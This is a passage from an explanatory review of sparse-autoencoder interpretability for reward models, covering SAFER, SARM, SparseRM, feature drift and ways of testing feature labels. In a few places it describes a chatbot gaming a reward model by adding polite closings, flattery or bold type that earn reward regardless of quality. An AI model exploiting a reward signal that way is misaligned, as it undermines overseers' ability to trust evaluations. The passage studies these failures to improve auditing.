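4. Score each preference pair by how strongly these features favour the chosen answer.

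For the last step, let Φ be the total activation of the kept features with positive contrast scores minus the total for those with negative ones. The score of a pair is

Φ(chosen) / length of chosen − Φ(rejected) / length of rejected

Lengths are in tokens. Every kept feature has the same weight, whatever its effect on the reward. If a pair scores very low, the chosen answer looks less safe than the rejected one, so Shi and colleagues treat the pair as a likely labelling error.

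On 500 random features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating to more than 80% and never differed by more than 2 points. This shows that people and GPT-4o read the examples similarly, but since both saw the same examples and used the same instructions, it can't show that the examples represent the feature well.

The instructions reserve a rating of 5 for strongly safety-related features and give "unsafe content or refusal" as examples. A feature for insults and a feature for declining to insult someone can therefore get the same rating, and only the sign of the contrast score distinguishes them.

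That sign clashes with the description for two of the seven features for which the paper gives both. Feature 1472, which GPT-4o described as content that promotes harm, was at least nearly four times as active in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones. Feature 11702 is on the list of negative features, but both GPT-4o and the human annotators described texts that discourage violence and encourage respect.

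The examples for feature 11702 suggest a reason. In one, a user asks for tips on a move in the video game *Dark Souls*. The rejected answer refuses because the move is violent, and the chosen answer helps. People dislike needless refusals, so a feature for cautious language can be more active in rejected answers without having anything to do with harm.

### Cleaning the training data

Shi and colleagues then removed the lowest-scoring pairs, trained new reward models on the rest and tested them on the safety part of RewardBench. For comparison, they removed the same number of pairs at random or by reward gap. Before any removal, the 1B model scored 92.30% and the 3B model 94.86%.

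| Pairs removed | 1B, random | 1B, reward gap | 1B, SAE features | 3B, random | 3B, reward gap | 3B, SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92.57 | 92.70 | 93.06 | 94.59 | 95.36 | 95.41 |
| 4% | 92.97 | 92.84 | 94.20 | 94.32 | 94.46 | 96.46 |
| 6% | 92.03 | 92.16 | 93.33 | 94.73 | 94.73 | 95.56 |
| 8% | 92.84 | 92.99 | 93.38 | 94.73 | 94.81 | 95.95 |
| 10% | 91.22 | 92.16 | 93.42 | 94.05 | 94.32 | 95.76 |

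The SAE features gave the best result for both models in every row, which would be unlikely if they carried no information about the quality of the pairs. But the gains are small. The safety part of RewardBench has 740 pairs, so the best improvements, 1.9 and 1.6 points, amount to about 14 and 12 more correct pairs. With random removal alone, the 1B model's score varied over a range of 1.75 points. The paper also reports different results at 8% in other tables, 92.86 for the 1B model and 94.83 for the 3B model.

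Some of the low-scoring pairs are probably not errors. One feature, described as refusal to give illegal guidance, has a strongly negative value for a pair about making an animated image from a copyrighted cartoon for personal use. The chosen answer explains how to do it and mentions the legal uncertainty, while the rejected one refuses. Many people would agree with that choice. Removing such pairs could teach the reward model to favour refusals, and an overall safety score might not reveal this change. In the opposite experiment, corrupting a small share of the data, selected using the same scores, made the reward models much worse at safety but hardly affected their chat scores.

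Shi and colleagues experimentally changed only one of the features they found, feature 3389, which they associate with refusals and discouraging violence. When they multiplied its activation in the reward model by five, the rewards of the chosen answers rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary chat pairs. So the feature affects the reward, and it is mostly inactive in ordinary chat. They report the rejected answer's reward for only one pair, where it didn't change, so the average effect on the reward gap is unknown.

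### How circular is the evidence?

Shi and colleagues trained the reward model on safety data, adapted the SAE to the same data, and chose features that differed between the safer and less safe answers. They then asked whether those features were relevant to safety. A positive answer is hardly surprising, because all three steps favored safety-related features.

The problem with the film reviews could also arise here. Suppose the SAE has a feature for numbered lists. Harmful answers often come as step-by-step instructions and refusals rarely do, so the feature would have a strongly negative contrast score. The texts in which it fires would be full of dangerous instructions, so a rater could easily give it a 5 for unsafe content.

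As a control, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 100 random features as well as the 100 with the largest contrast scores. Ratings for the high-contrast features clustered near 5, while those for the random features were spread across the scale, so GPT-4o wasn't calling everything a safety feature. But the random features weren't selected for differing between chosen and rejected answers, and the list feature would pass this test too. A stricter control would use features with equally large contrast scores from preference data about another subject, such as writing style, and show GPT-4o their activations on the safety texts.

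*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* shows how misleading it can be to select features by how well they separate high-reward from low-reward reasoning. It measures this separation with a silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they form tight, distinct clusters. The full set of 16,384 features scored 0.005. After the researchers kept only features that individually separated the groups, and projected them onto a map, the score rose to 0.79.

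Most of this separation came from whether the solution was complete. For example, 99% of the high-reward texts contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others. When the researchers repeated the analysis with an SAE trained on ordinary text, no feature passed the selection threshold, and even the 50 features that differed most scored 0.02. They concluded that the earlier score of 0.79 came from fitting the SAE and choosing the features on the same data.

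*SAFER* is less open to this criticism because its final test uses new reward models and a separate benchmark, so selecting the features can't guarantee the result. The method also worked to some extent with an SAE trained only on general web text. Removing 8% of pairs according to that SAE's features raised the 1B model's safety score to 93.51, but removing 4% lowered it to 90.27.

Even so, the benchmark results are better evidence that the features are useful than that their descriptions are accurate. A pair's score depends on activation strengths, so the 32 features would pick out the same pairs even if all their descriptions were wrong. GPT-4o's ratings affect the results only by determining which features are kept. To find out whether the ratings help, one could compare the 32 features with 32 others that have equally large contrast scores but low safety ratings. Shi and colleagues varied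 the number of features, the layer and the size of the SAE, but don't report this comparison.

The distinction matters when researchers draw conclusions from the names. In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla studied safety-trained reward models with an information bottleneck, a component intended to filter out irrelevant cues by limiting how much information passes through. They trained SAEs on the activations just before and just after it. The features they classed as spurious disappeared completely, while those related to safety became weaker. If some of the "spurious" features tracked useful properties, their loss would be a drawback of the bottleneck. One reason to consider this possibility is that a standard reward model had a higher average score on RewardBench than the best version with a bottleneck.

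## What happens when the reward is computed directly from features?

The studies described so far attached an SAE to a finished reward model. In that setup, the features never fully account for the reward, because of the reconstruction error or what later layers do. Zhang and colleagues instead built a reward model that computes the reward only from the features. They call it SARM (Sparse Autoencoder-Enhanced Reward Model) and published it at the AAAI conference in 2026.

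### Building SARM

SARM starts as an ordinary Llama-3 language model.

1. Run about a billion tokens of web text through the model and train a TopK SAE on activations from the middle layer, using only the last token of each sentence. Zhang and colleagues chose this token, usually a punctuation mark, because they wanted features for the content of whole sentences rather than single words.
2. Discard all the layers after the middle one, along with the SAE's decoder.
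3. Freeze the SAE's encoder and put a linear head on top of it, with one weight for each feature.
4. Train the head and the remaining lower layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The reward is then r = Σ z_i w_i, where z_i is the strength of feature i at the last token of the answer and w_i is its weight in the head.

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama has 32 layers and activations with 4,096 entries. SARM keeps 16 of the layers. Its SAE has 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 features, of which the 3/64 × 4,096 = 192 with the largest values stay active for each answer. The resulting model, SARM-4B, has 4.3 billion parameters.

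Zhang and colleagues write that rewards trace back to "a small number of interpretable features". Each answer has 192 active features, which is only 0.3% of the total but still a long list for a person to read, and comparing two answers can involve up to 384. Some of these features will have no name, because GPT-4o could describe only those that fired in the labelling data.

A few features might still account for most of the reward difference between two answers. The paper gives the weights of 10 features in its case studies, and the largest has a magnitude of 0.000885. For that feature alone to produce a reward gap of 1.4, enough for an 80% preference, its activation would have to differ by about 1,600 between the two answers. The paper doesn't give activation strengths, so it is unclear whether a handful of features usually decides a comparison or hundreds each add a little.

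Shortening the list of active features seems to reduce performance only slightly. In a version built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, cutting the list from 144 features to 48 lowered the benchmark score from 62.5 to 62.0.

### What the benchmark scores show

Zhang and colleagues tested SARM on RewardBench 2, where the overall score is the average of six categories. They also tried an encoder with random starting weights and an SAE trained on all tokens instead of sentence endings.

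| Model | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 73.6 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 |
| SAE trained on all tokens | 71.5 | 68.0 | 40.6 | 62.3 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Random encoder | 68.4 | 65.7 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 |
| Skywork, full 8B model | 71.8 | 69.7 | 40.6 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 71.7 |

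SARM-4B had the best overall score in the paper's comparison, ahead of GPT-4.1, which scored 72.3. The comparison left out many stronger models, and SARM-4B ranked 18th on the public leaderboard in December 2025, according to *SARM*, the page where the developers distribute the model. Still, a reward model that keeps half the layers and computes its reward from 192 numbers does about as well as a conventional one of the same family. About two thirds of SARM-4B's lead over the Skywork model comes from the Ties category, which uses questions with several equally good answers, but it does worse on safety.

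The random encoder is the more revealing comparison because its units had no meaning when training began. The model still lost only 5.2 points overall and did slightly better at math, so most of the benchmark performance doesn't depend on features that people can name. The pretrained features do help, but a good score isn't evidence that they are interpretable. The paper doesn't test a half-depth model with an ordinary linear head, which would show how much the SAE itself helps or hurts.

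### Turning up a safety feature

If the reward is a sum over features, a developer should be able to change what the model prefers by editing one weight. To test this, Zhang and colleagues picked the feature with the highest contrast score (the measure from *SAFER*) on safety data from another benchmark, RM-Bench. They multiplied its weight by a constant and recomputed the rewards on RewardBench 2. Rewards for the chosen answers to safety prompts rose clearly, while the distribution for all other answers barely changed.

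Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because multiplying w_i by c changes each reward by (c − 1) z_i w_i. The test can therefore only show where the feature is active. That is still useful, since the feature was chosen on one dataset and was active in the right part of another.

However, the "other answers" combine the rejected answers to safety prompts with answers on every other subject. If the feature was also active on some of the rejected safety answers, their rewards would rise too, but the increase could be hard to see in a plot dominated by other subjects. The average reward gap within safety pairs would have been a better measure. The test also doesn't distinguish a feature for ethical reasoning from one for the standard wording of a refusal, because either could be active mainly in the chosen safety answers.

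### Can a frozen feature change its meaning?

Freezing the encoder fixes the direction that each feature responds to, but the layers below the encoder are retrained, and they determine which texts produce activations in that direction.

Suppose a "compliment" feature fires when the second entry of an activation exceeds 1, with a strength equal to the excess. Before reward training, an answer with a numbered list produces the activation (10, 0.5, 2), so the feature doesn't fire. Because annotators tend to prefer lists and the feature has a positive weight, training can raise the reward of such answers by moving their activation to (10, 2, 2). The compliment feature now fires on lists at strength 1, although its encoder hasn't changed. The two activations have a cosine of 0.99, so comparing raw activations would hardly reveal the change.

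SARM's training encourages such changes in the lower layers and does nothing to limit them, because the Bradley-Terry loss contains no term for keeping the features as they were. There is some reason to think the lower layers changed a good deal. Nadaf found that most of the reward gap in the Skywork model appeared only near the end of the network, but SARM must score the answer from what the network has computed by its midpoint. Either the necessary information was already there, in directions Nadaf's measure ignores, or retraining moved some of the computation into earlier layers.

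Zhang and colleagues don't measure the drift. They could do so with little effort by running the same texts through the original and retrained layers, passing both sets of activations through the frozen encoder, and counting how often the same features fire. Keeping the encoder frozen would also avoid a problem in studies that retrain the SAE as the model changes. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* explains that retraining an SAE moves its features even when the model stays the same.

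Related experiments suggest that the drift could be substantial. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model on four tasks, including judging whether one sentence implies another, and then passed its activations through SAEs trained on the original model.

| Layer (of 26) | Cosine of raw activations | Cosine of feature strengths |
|---|---|---|
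| 7 | 0.996 | 0.874 |
| 13 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 22 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

Layer 13 is the closest match to SARM's position halfway up the network. The number for that layer can't be assumed to hold for SARM, which used a learning rate five times lower and far more data. A lower cosine also doesn't prove that the features' meanings have changed. A model trained on safety data might represent danger more strongly in the same texts, and a danger feature would then have higher activations while still meaning danger.

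Other work is more reassuring. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* found that SAEs trained on the middle layers of the Mistral-7B and small Qwen base models worked nearly as well on the chat models as SAEs trained on the chat models themselves, although the same approach failed on an early Gemma model. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of features. Those features were tied to the skill being trained, which makes this result less reassuring for a reward model. In SARM, the features that shift could be the ones that matter most to the reward.

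Good reconstruction after fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that an SAE's features have been preserved. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuned an image model and tested it with an SAE trained on the original. Ordinary fine-tuning ruined the reconstruction and preserved only 19% of the original features. Adding a penalty on changes to the activations kept the reconstruction almost as good as before, with 23% of the variance unexplained instead of 22%, but still preserved only 67% of the features.

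A possible remedy, also from Morelli and colleagues, is to penalise the fine-tuned model for activating features that were inactive for the same image in the original model, and for changes that the SAE can't express. Adding similar penalties to SARM's training would make a compliment feature less likely to start activating on lists, but would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

### The published labels beside their texts

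Drift weakens the main reason for expecting each feature to have a single clear meaning, which is that SAE training produced it. SARM's labels are still current, because GPT-4o wrote them from texts that activated the features in the finished reward model, but they need evidence of their own. Zhang and colleagues print a few example texts for each feature in their case studies.

Feature 60427, "ethical considerations", has a positive weight. One of its three examples warns against asking for sensitive information by email, and another proposes a discussion of equality and respect. The remaining example is the closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." GPT-4o nevertheless reported no clear deviations from the theme. An almost identical line appears among the examples for feature 36785, labeled "guidance and support".

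A feature for polite endings or changes of subject would fit the three examples at least as well as one for ethics. The difference matters because a chatbot can add a polite ending to any answer. Riggs found a similar weakness in an older reward model, which gave extra reward for "Thank you. No problem!"

Other labels have similar problems:

- Feature 58353, "calculations and programming", and feature 5500, "general advice", share an example, a sentence about making code reusable. The other two examples for feature 58353 both end with a boxed final answer, so the feature may partly track whether a solution is complete.
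- Feature 13950, "derogatory and offensive", has a negative weight. One of its examples advises the reader to live frugally, move often and use aliases, which is suspicious advice but not an insult.
- Feature 33101, "profanity", which appears in Zhang and colleagues' diagram of the method, fires on "I made a decision to stop cussing." It may respond to swearing as a subject, in which case a negative weight would also penalise advice on how to stop.

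A few examples can't establish what a feature responds to, and these may be unrepresentative. But the paper presents them as evidence of interpretability, so they should be among the clearer cases. GPT-4o was instructed to judge how consistent the examples were with each other. It was not instructed to test the label on new texts, which would help show whether the label is too broad or too narrow.

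### SparseRM leaves the language model alone

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, avoid drift during reward training by not retraining the language model at all. They use existing public SAEs and train only a small scoring network:

1. Run chosen and rejected answers through the language model and the SAE, and record which features fire at the last token.
2. For each feature, subtract the share of rejected answers in which it fires from the share of chosen answers. Keep the 128 features that most favour the chosen answers and the 128 that most favour the rejected ones.
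3. Compute the dot product of the activation with each of the 256 decoder directions.
4. Feed these 256 numbers into a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, which outputs the reward.

This method matched or beat most of the conventional reward models that Liu and colleagues trained on the same data, using about 1,000 training pairs per dataset and less than 1% as many trained parameters. The table gives accuracy on Gemma-2-9B for two safety datasets and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

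| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected decoder directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Feature strengths | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

On TruthfulQA, choosing the directions with an SAE instead of at random removes about 30% of the errors. But random directions already achieve most of the accuracy, so high accuracy is again weak evidence that the model scores answers using nameable concepts.

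Liu and colleagues argue that the real advantage appears when the reward model judges text written by a chatbot. They used it to filter a chatbot's training pairs, and the resulting chatbots scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those trained with a reward model that used the whole activation. They credit the structure of the SAE directions, but reducing the activation to 256 numbers might have the same effect, and they don't report this test for random directions.

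SparseRM is also less transparent than SARM. Its scoring network can combine its inputs nonlinearly, so the reward no longer splits into one contribution per feature. The inputs are also dot products with the features' decoder directions rather than feature strengths. In the worked example from the first section, feature 2 was off for the activation (3, 1), but its decoder direction (0, 1) has a dot product of 1 with that activation. SparseRM would pass that 1 to the scoring network. A label based on the texts where a feature fires is little help in interpreting this number when the feature is off. Using the strengths themselves lowers accuracy by about 2 points, as the last row of the table shows.

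For TruthfulQA, Liu and colleagues looked up the top ten features on Neuronpedia, a public website that describes SAE features. They say four directly concern judging whether statements are correct. The website's descriptions link these four to conclusions and summaries (feature 86761), denying or disagreeing (feature 13277), jokes and pranks (feature 11930), and false remarks (feature 4128).

Only the last description clearly fits. Negation has a simpler explanation, because correct answers to questions about misconceptions often deny something. A feature that fires on "no" and "not" could separate true from false answers in this dataset without tracking truth, and it would fail on questions where the correct answer is yes. Even if all four features concerned correctness, the other six in the top ten would remain unexplained.

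### What a transparent sum guarantees

In SARM, unlike in an ordinary reward model, the reward gap between any two answers to the same prompt is exactly the sum of the feature contributions (z_i⁺ − z_i⁻) w_i. An auditor can rank these contributions by size, see how many it takes to explain the gap, and predict exactly how editing one weight will change the reward of every answer whose activations are known.

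All of this would remain true if someone shuffled the feature names. The guarantee covers feature 60427, and it extends to ethics only as far as the feature's activity matches ethical content. Suppose a developer doubles the feature's weight to make a chatbot more ethical. If the feature also fires on polite closing lines, an answer that ends with "feel free to ask" gets a bonus too. That bonus is correctly attributed to the feature but labelled "ethical considerations". Reinforcement learning will then favour the closing line, because it is easier to produce than good ethical judgement.

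The sum also doesn't show why a feature fired. That depends on sixteen retrained layers, which are as hard to interpret as those of any other language model. If those layers have learned to detect flattery and activate a feature called "guidance and support" in response, the auditor will see a reward for guidance. A wrong name is arguably more dangerous in SARM than in an ordinary reward model, because the exact arithmetic encourages auditors to trust the name more than they should.

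## How does a feature get its name, and how can the name be checked?

GPT-4o wrote the labels in the SARM paper after reading a few texts per feature. Most SAE features are named this way because people can't read examples for tens of thousands of features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats such a description as a hypothesis about how the feature behaves. Careful researchers therefore also test whether the label predicts where the feature fires.

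### Writing a label and scoring it

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, followed a typical recipe:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and record where the feature fires.
2. Collect up to 15 texts in which it fires most strongly.
3. Show them to a language model, in this case GPT-4o-mini, and ask for a short description of what they share.
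4. Build a test set of 100 texts: 50 in which the feature fires, at varying strengths, and 50 random ones in which it doesn't.
5. Give a separate GPT-4o-mini the description and ask it to predict, for each test text, whether the feature fires. The share of correct answers is the label's score, and guessing would give about 0.5.

The strongest examples may not be typical, so some researchers also show the labelling model weaker ones. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), the labelling model read 40 texts, four from each of ten bands of activation strength. *Group-SAE* (2024) calls the test in step 5 detection and pairs it with a stricter test called fuzzing, which checks whether the description also identifies the individual tokens that trigger the feature.

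Vague labels can score well on both detection and fuzzing. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows a feature whose examples are news sentences in which someone "said in a statement" or "said in an email". The label begins "structural elements in discourse" and also mentions prepositional phrases, which occur in almost any text. The label still scored 0.84 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing.

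### What a high score leaves out

Suppose 300 of 10,000 answers contain flattery, and a feature labelled "flattery" fires on 100 answers.

| | Flattery present | Flattery absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Feature silent | 205 | 9,695 | 9,900 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The feature's precision, the share of its firings that involve flattery, is 95%. Its recall, the share of flattering answers in which it fires, is only 32%. People who read only the cases where the feature fires will think the label is excellent, because they never see the flattering answers it misses. The agreement between GPT-4o and human annotators in *SAFER* therefore does not measure recall.

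The scoring test includes answers from the second row, but the problem barely lowers the score. Only 2% of the silent answers contain flattery, so a random sample of 50 will include about one. A judge who recognises flattery perfectly and follows the label will be right on about 47.5 of the 50 firing answers and 49 of the 50 silent ones, for a score of about 0.96. If the feature fired on all 300 flattering answers with the same precision, the score would rise only to 0.975.

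The test is more informative when the texts on which the feature is silent are harder to distinguish from those on which it fires. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds as many as 50 texts on which that feature is silent but another with a similar decoder direction fires. If half the silent texts in the flattery test contained flattery, the score would drop to about 0.73.

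*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a real case of the same problem. A feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a label that covers every use of "stop" gets a high score. The paper describes such labels as having good recall and poor precision because it measures how well the label predicts the feature. The terms are reversed in the flattery example because an auditor wants to know how well the feature detects what the label names.

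### How reliably does a feature fire?

Measuring recall requires texts that contain the concept, whether or not the feature fires on them. A language model could write texts that fit the label, but if the feature didn't fire, the label could be wrong or the feature could be missing cases of the concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity by leaving out the label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts in which a feature fired and asked for 10 new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts in which it fires. For a feature that responds to watermelons, the new texts might mention a watermelon-eating contest or a craving for watermelon.

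They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled features, they kept the 2,061 that fired often enough and still fired when the example texts were cut to about 20 tokens. Most scored well on the test, but of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth of the new texts.

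To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, human annotators judged 62 texts that had failed to activate well-labelled features, without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% for real examples held back as a control. Most of the failures were therefore due to the features rather than to poor imitations.

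Wider SAEs, which have more features, were less reliable. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues also compared seven SAE designs on smaller SAEs, and average sensitivity fell with width in all seven. One known cause is absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one. Widening an SAE to get more precise features may therefore make the features miss more of what they appear to detect.

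These averages probably make features look more reliable than they are, because the selection left out rare features and those that need a long context. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) finds that in TopK SAEs, failures under rewording are concentrated in rare features and occur near the cutoff for staying active. In the SAE from *SAFER*, only the 64 strongest features stay on. If a paraphrase strengthens the 65th feature just enough to overtake the 64th, the 64th drops to zero even though its own input hasn't changed. Flattery or threats may be rare in the training text, so the features an auditor cares about could be among the less reliable ones.

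A feature can have high sensitivity and still have low recall for its label. Suppose the flattery feature fires whenever an answer praises the user's question, and at no other time. All 15 examples will contain such praise, and so will the new texts, so its sensitivity will be 1.0. The feature will still miss flattery about the user's writing or looks. It is reliable but needs a narrower name. If a feature's sensitivity is low, changing the label will not fix it. An auditor who wants to use the name "flattery" needs to test both sensitivity and recall, using flattering texts collected without reference to the feature to test recall.

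### Would a random autoencoder score as well?

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether good label scores are evidence that an SAE has learned anything meaningful. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
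- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

They used the recipe above to score labels for 200 features from each SAE. With BatchTopK, a version of TopK that picks the strongest activations across a batch of texts, the average score was 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Some features in the handicapped SAEs had appealing labels, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Taken at face value, the result means that a score near 0.9 isn't enough to show that training found the model's own concepts.

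Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply to the soft-frozen comparison that requiring a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction leaves plenty of room to learn. If a concept direction c is at right angles to a random starting direction u, the vector 0.8u + 0.6c satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has essentially no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 or more with any starting direction. That rules out a near-perfect match, but not a feature that points substantially towards the concept.

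A second reply is that a label describes when a feature fires, which depends on the encoder, and both frozen-decoder versions still train the encoder. Freezing the encoder is a fairer test of labels, and it gave much worse results, with only about 30% of features scoring above 0.7. It is still striking that even these scored so well. A likely reason is that a high threshold on a random direction picks out the texts at one extreme, which often have something in common that a language model can describe.

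Korznikov and colleagues argue that testing SAE features one by one is fair, even if SAEs represent concepts with groups of features, because people label and edit features individually. They also found that the ordinary SAEs' lead remained small, at 3 to 8%, when a classifier could use five features at once.

Their other experiment is harder to dismiss because they knew which directions the SAEs should find. They built artificial activations from 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. This test may be harder than the real case, since it has one active direction for every five dimensions, while the SAEs on Gemma used about one per 14.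 But it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the directions that produced them.

Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and don't conclude that the method has failed. For their label test, they randomly chose texts that don't activate the feature. These are easy to tell apart from texts that do, so harder examples might separate trained features from random ones. For a reward model, the obvious safeguard is to train a frozen-encoder SAE on the same activations and report its label scores next to those of the normally trained SAE.

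### What triggers a feature and what it changes

Even a perfect label of this kind describes only the texts that switch a feature on, not what the model does as a result. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study the two separately by working from the weights, without example texts. They find which words trigger the feature by comparing its encoder direction with the vectors for input tokens. They find which words it promotes by comparing its decoder direction with the vectors the model uses to choose its next word.

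In Llama-3.1-8B, many early features have a recognisable set of input words, but almost none have a recognisable set of output words. The reverse is true in the late layers. A label based on triggers is therefore most natural for early features, whose effects are the hardest to interpret.

Liu and Deng also looked for features that steer attention in the next layer, by changing either which tokens a token attends to or how much attention it receives. Switching off such a feature typically changed the attention pattern at least nine times as much as switching off a comparable feature. A description of the texts that trigger the feature would miss this role. The study calls a feature "semantic" if it is tied to a tight cluster of similar words, as about a quarter of the features in the Gemma models are. The rest could still represent something broader, such as a tone of voice, so the figure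 doesn't estimate how many features have a meaning.

A feature's effect can also vary from text to text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish value-like features, which carry a fixed piece of information such as a city's country, from pointer-like features, which support an operation such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They found the pointer-like features by looking for features that were active in at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever the words involved. In one task, the model had to find trigger words among distractors and give the matching answer. Removing nine of these pointer-like features from a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine other, similarly active features left it at 94% on average.

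Hoang and colleagues then removed features one at a time and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. If a feature always did the same thing, the changes would point in the same direction every time. That was true of only 3 of 239 pointer-like cases and 25 of 10,632 value-like ones that had enough data. This is expected for copying, since a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise the scores of different words. The value-like features more often had effects confined to a few directions, but rarely to one. The experiments cover one layer of one small model, and many features fitted none of the patterns tested.

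A reward model doesn't predict a next word, so a feature can't be named after the words it promotes. The feature's final effect on each answer is a single number, the change in reward. For a feature at an early layer, that number can be positive for one answer and negative for another. For example, a feature might fire when an answer repeats a figure the user gave, and later layers might use it to raise the reward by 1 when the figure is right and lower it by 1 when the figure is wrong. If half the figures are right, the average effect is zero, even though the feature changes the reward every time. An auditor should look at the spread of effects across answers as well as the average.

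Attention also matters more here because it has to carry the effect of earlier features to the last token. The same trigger may have a large effect in one answer and none in another, depending on what the later tokens attend to.

### The feature that marks "key features"

A plausible feature name can mislead. GPT-4o-mini labelled feature 10175 in layer 3 of Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, "sections highlighting key features or attributes of items or concepts". Sun and colleagues, who found it while looking for formatting features in reward models, print three of its strongest examples. One introduces two members of a company's team, and the others are house listings that advertise fresh paint and new central heating. In all three, the feature responds to the pair of asterisks that Markdown, a simple formatting language, uses for bold type.

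The label is understandable, because people use bold type to highlight things, and a text with bold type usually does contain key features of something. The label could therefore get a good detection score, since most of the firing texts would fit it and many random texts would not. But the labelling model described what the writers were emphasising and did not mention the bold type they used to emphasise it.

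Other labels in the set have the same fault. For example, feature 49738 is labelled "terms related to software installation and usage instructions", but it responds to Markdown headings and code blocks, which are common in software manuals. GPT-4o-mini did correctly label one formatting feature. It described feature 46824, a layer 0 feature that fires on double asterisks, as "formatting elements or emphasis".

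The choice between the two names matters a lot for a reward model. If raising feature 10175 raises the reward, the official label suggests that the model rewards answers that pick out the important points, which sounds like good judgement. The asterisks suggest that it rewards bold type, which a chatbot can add to any answer, including a wrong one.

Two edited texts are enough to tell the names apart.

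| Test text | Prediction if the feature detects key attributes | Prediction if it detects bold markers |
|---|---|---|
| A house listing that stresses its best points in plain text | Fires | Silent |
| A dull sentence with "the" in bold | Silent | Fires |

Sun and colleagues did something close to the first test when they selected features that were more active in Markdown answers than in plain versions with the same wording. Their result favours the formatting explanation, and the printed examples narrow it to bold type. They don't report how much this feature alone changes the reward. One could measure that by repeating Riggs's test with asterisks in place of phrases and seeing how much of the bonus for bold type disappears when the feature is switched off. If none of it does, "bold marker" is still the right name for what triggers the feature, but the bonus must come from somewhere else.

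## How are features matched to the direction of a named concept?

Sun and colleagues found the bold-type feature because they were already looking for formatting. An auditor worried about flattery can also start from the concept, by computing a direction for flattery from example texts and then finding the SAE feature that best matches it. The result depends on how the auditor computes the direction and defines a match.

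### Two recipes for a concept direction

The simpler recipe is a difference of means. It uses pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without, such as a flattering answer and a plain answer to the same prompt. The researcher subtracts one activation from the other, averages over the pairs and scales the result to length 1:

m = average of (h_with − h_without), v = m / ‖m‖

Nadaf's library computes its concept directions this way. The vector m can also serve as a classifier. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) describes a version that takes the dot product of m with a new activation and applies σ to get a probability.

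The other method is to train a linear probe, usually by logistic regression. The probe estimates the probability that a text contains the concept as σ(p · h + b), and training adjusts p and b to fit the labels. The trained vector p is the concept direction.

The two methods can give different directions even when the data are perfect. Suppose flattery adds (1, 0) to an activation, and enthusiasm of strength s adds (s, s). Flattering answers then have the activation (1 + s, s) and plain ones (s, s). If enthusiasm is equally common in both groups, the difference of means is (1, 0), which is what flattery adds. But a probe separates the groups better with (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the enthusiasm and leaves 1 for flattering answers and 0 for plain ones. Neither direction is wrong, but the cosine between them is only 0.71.

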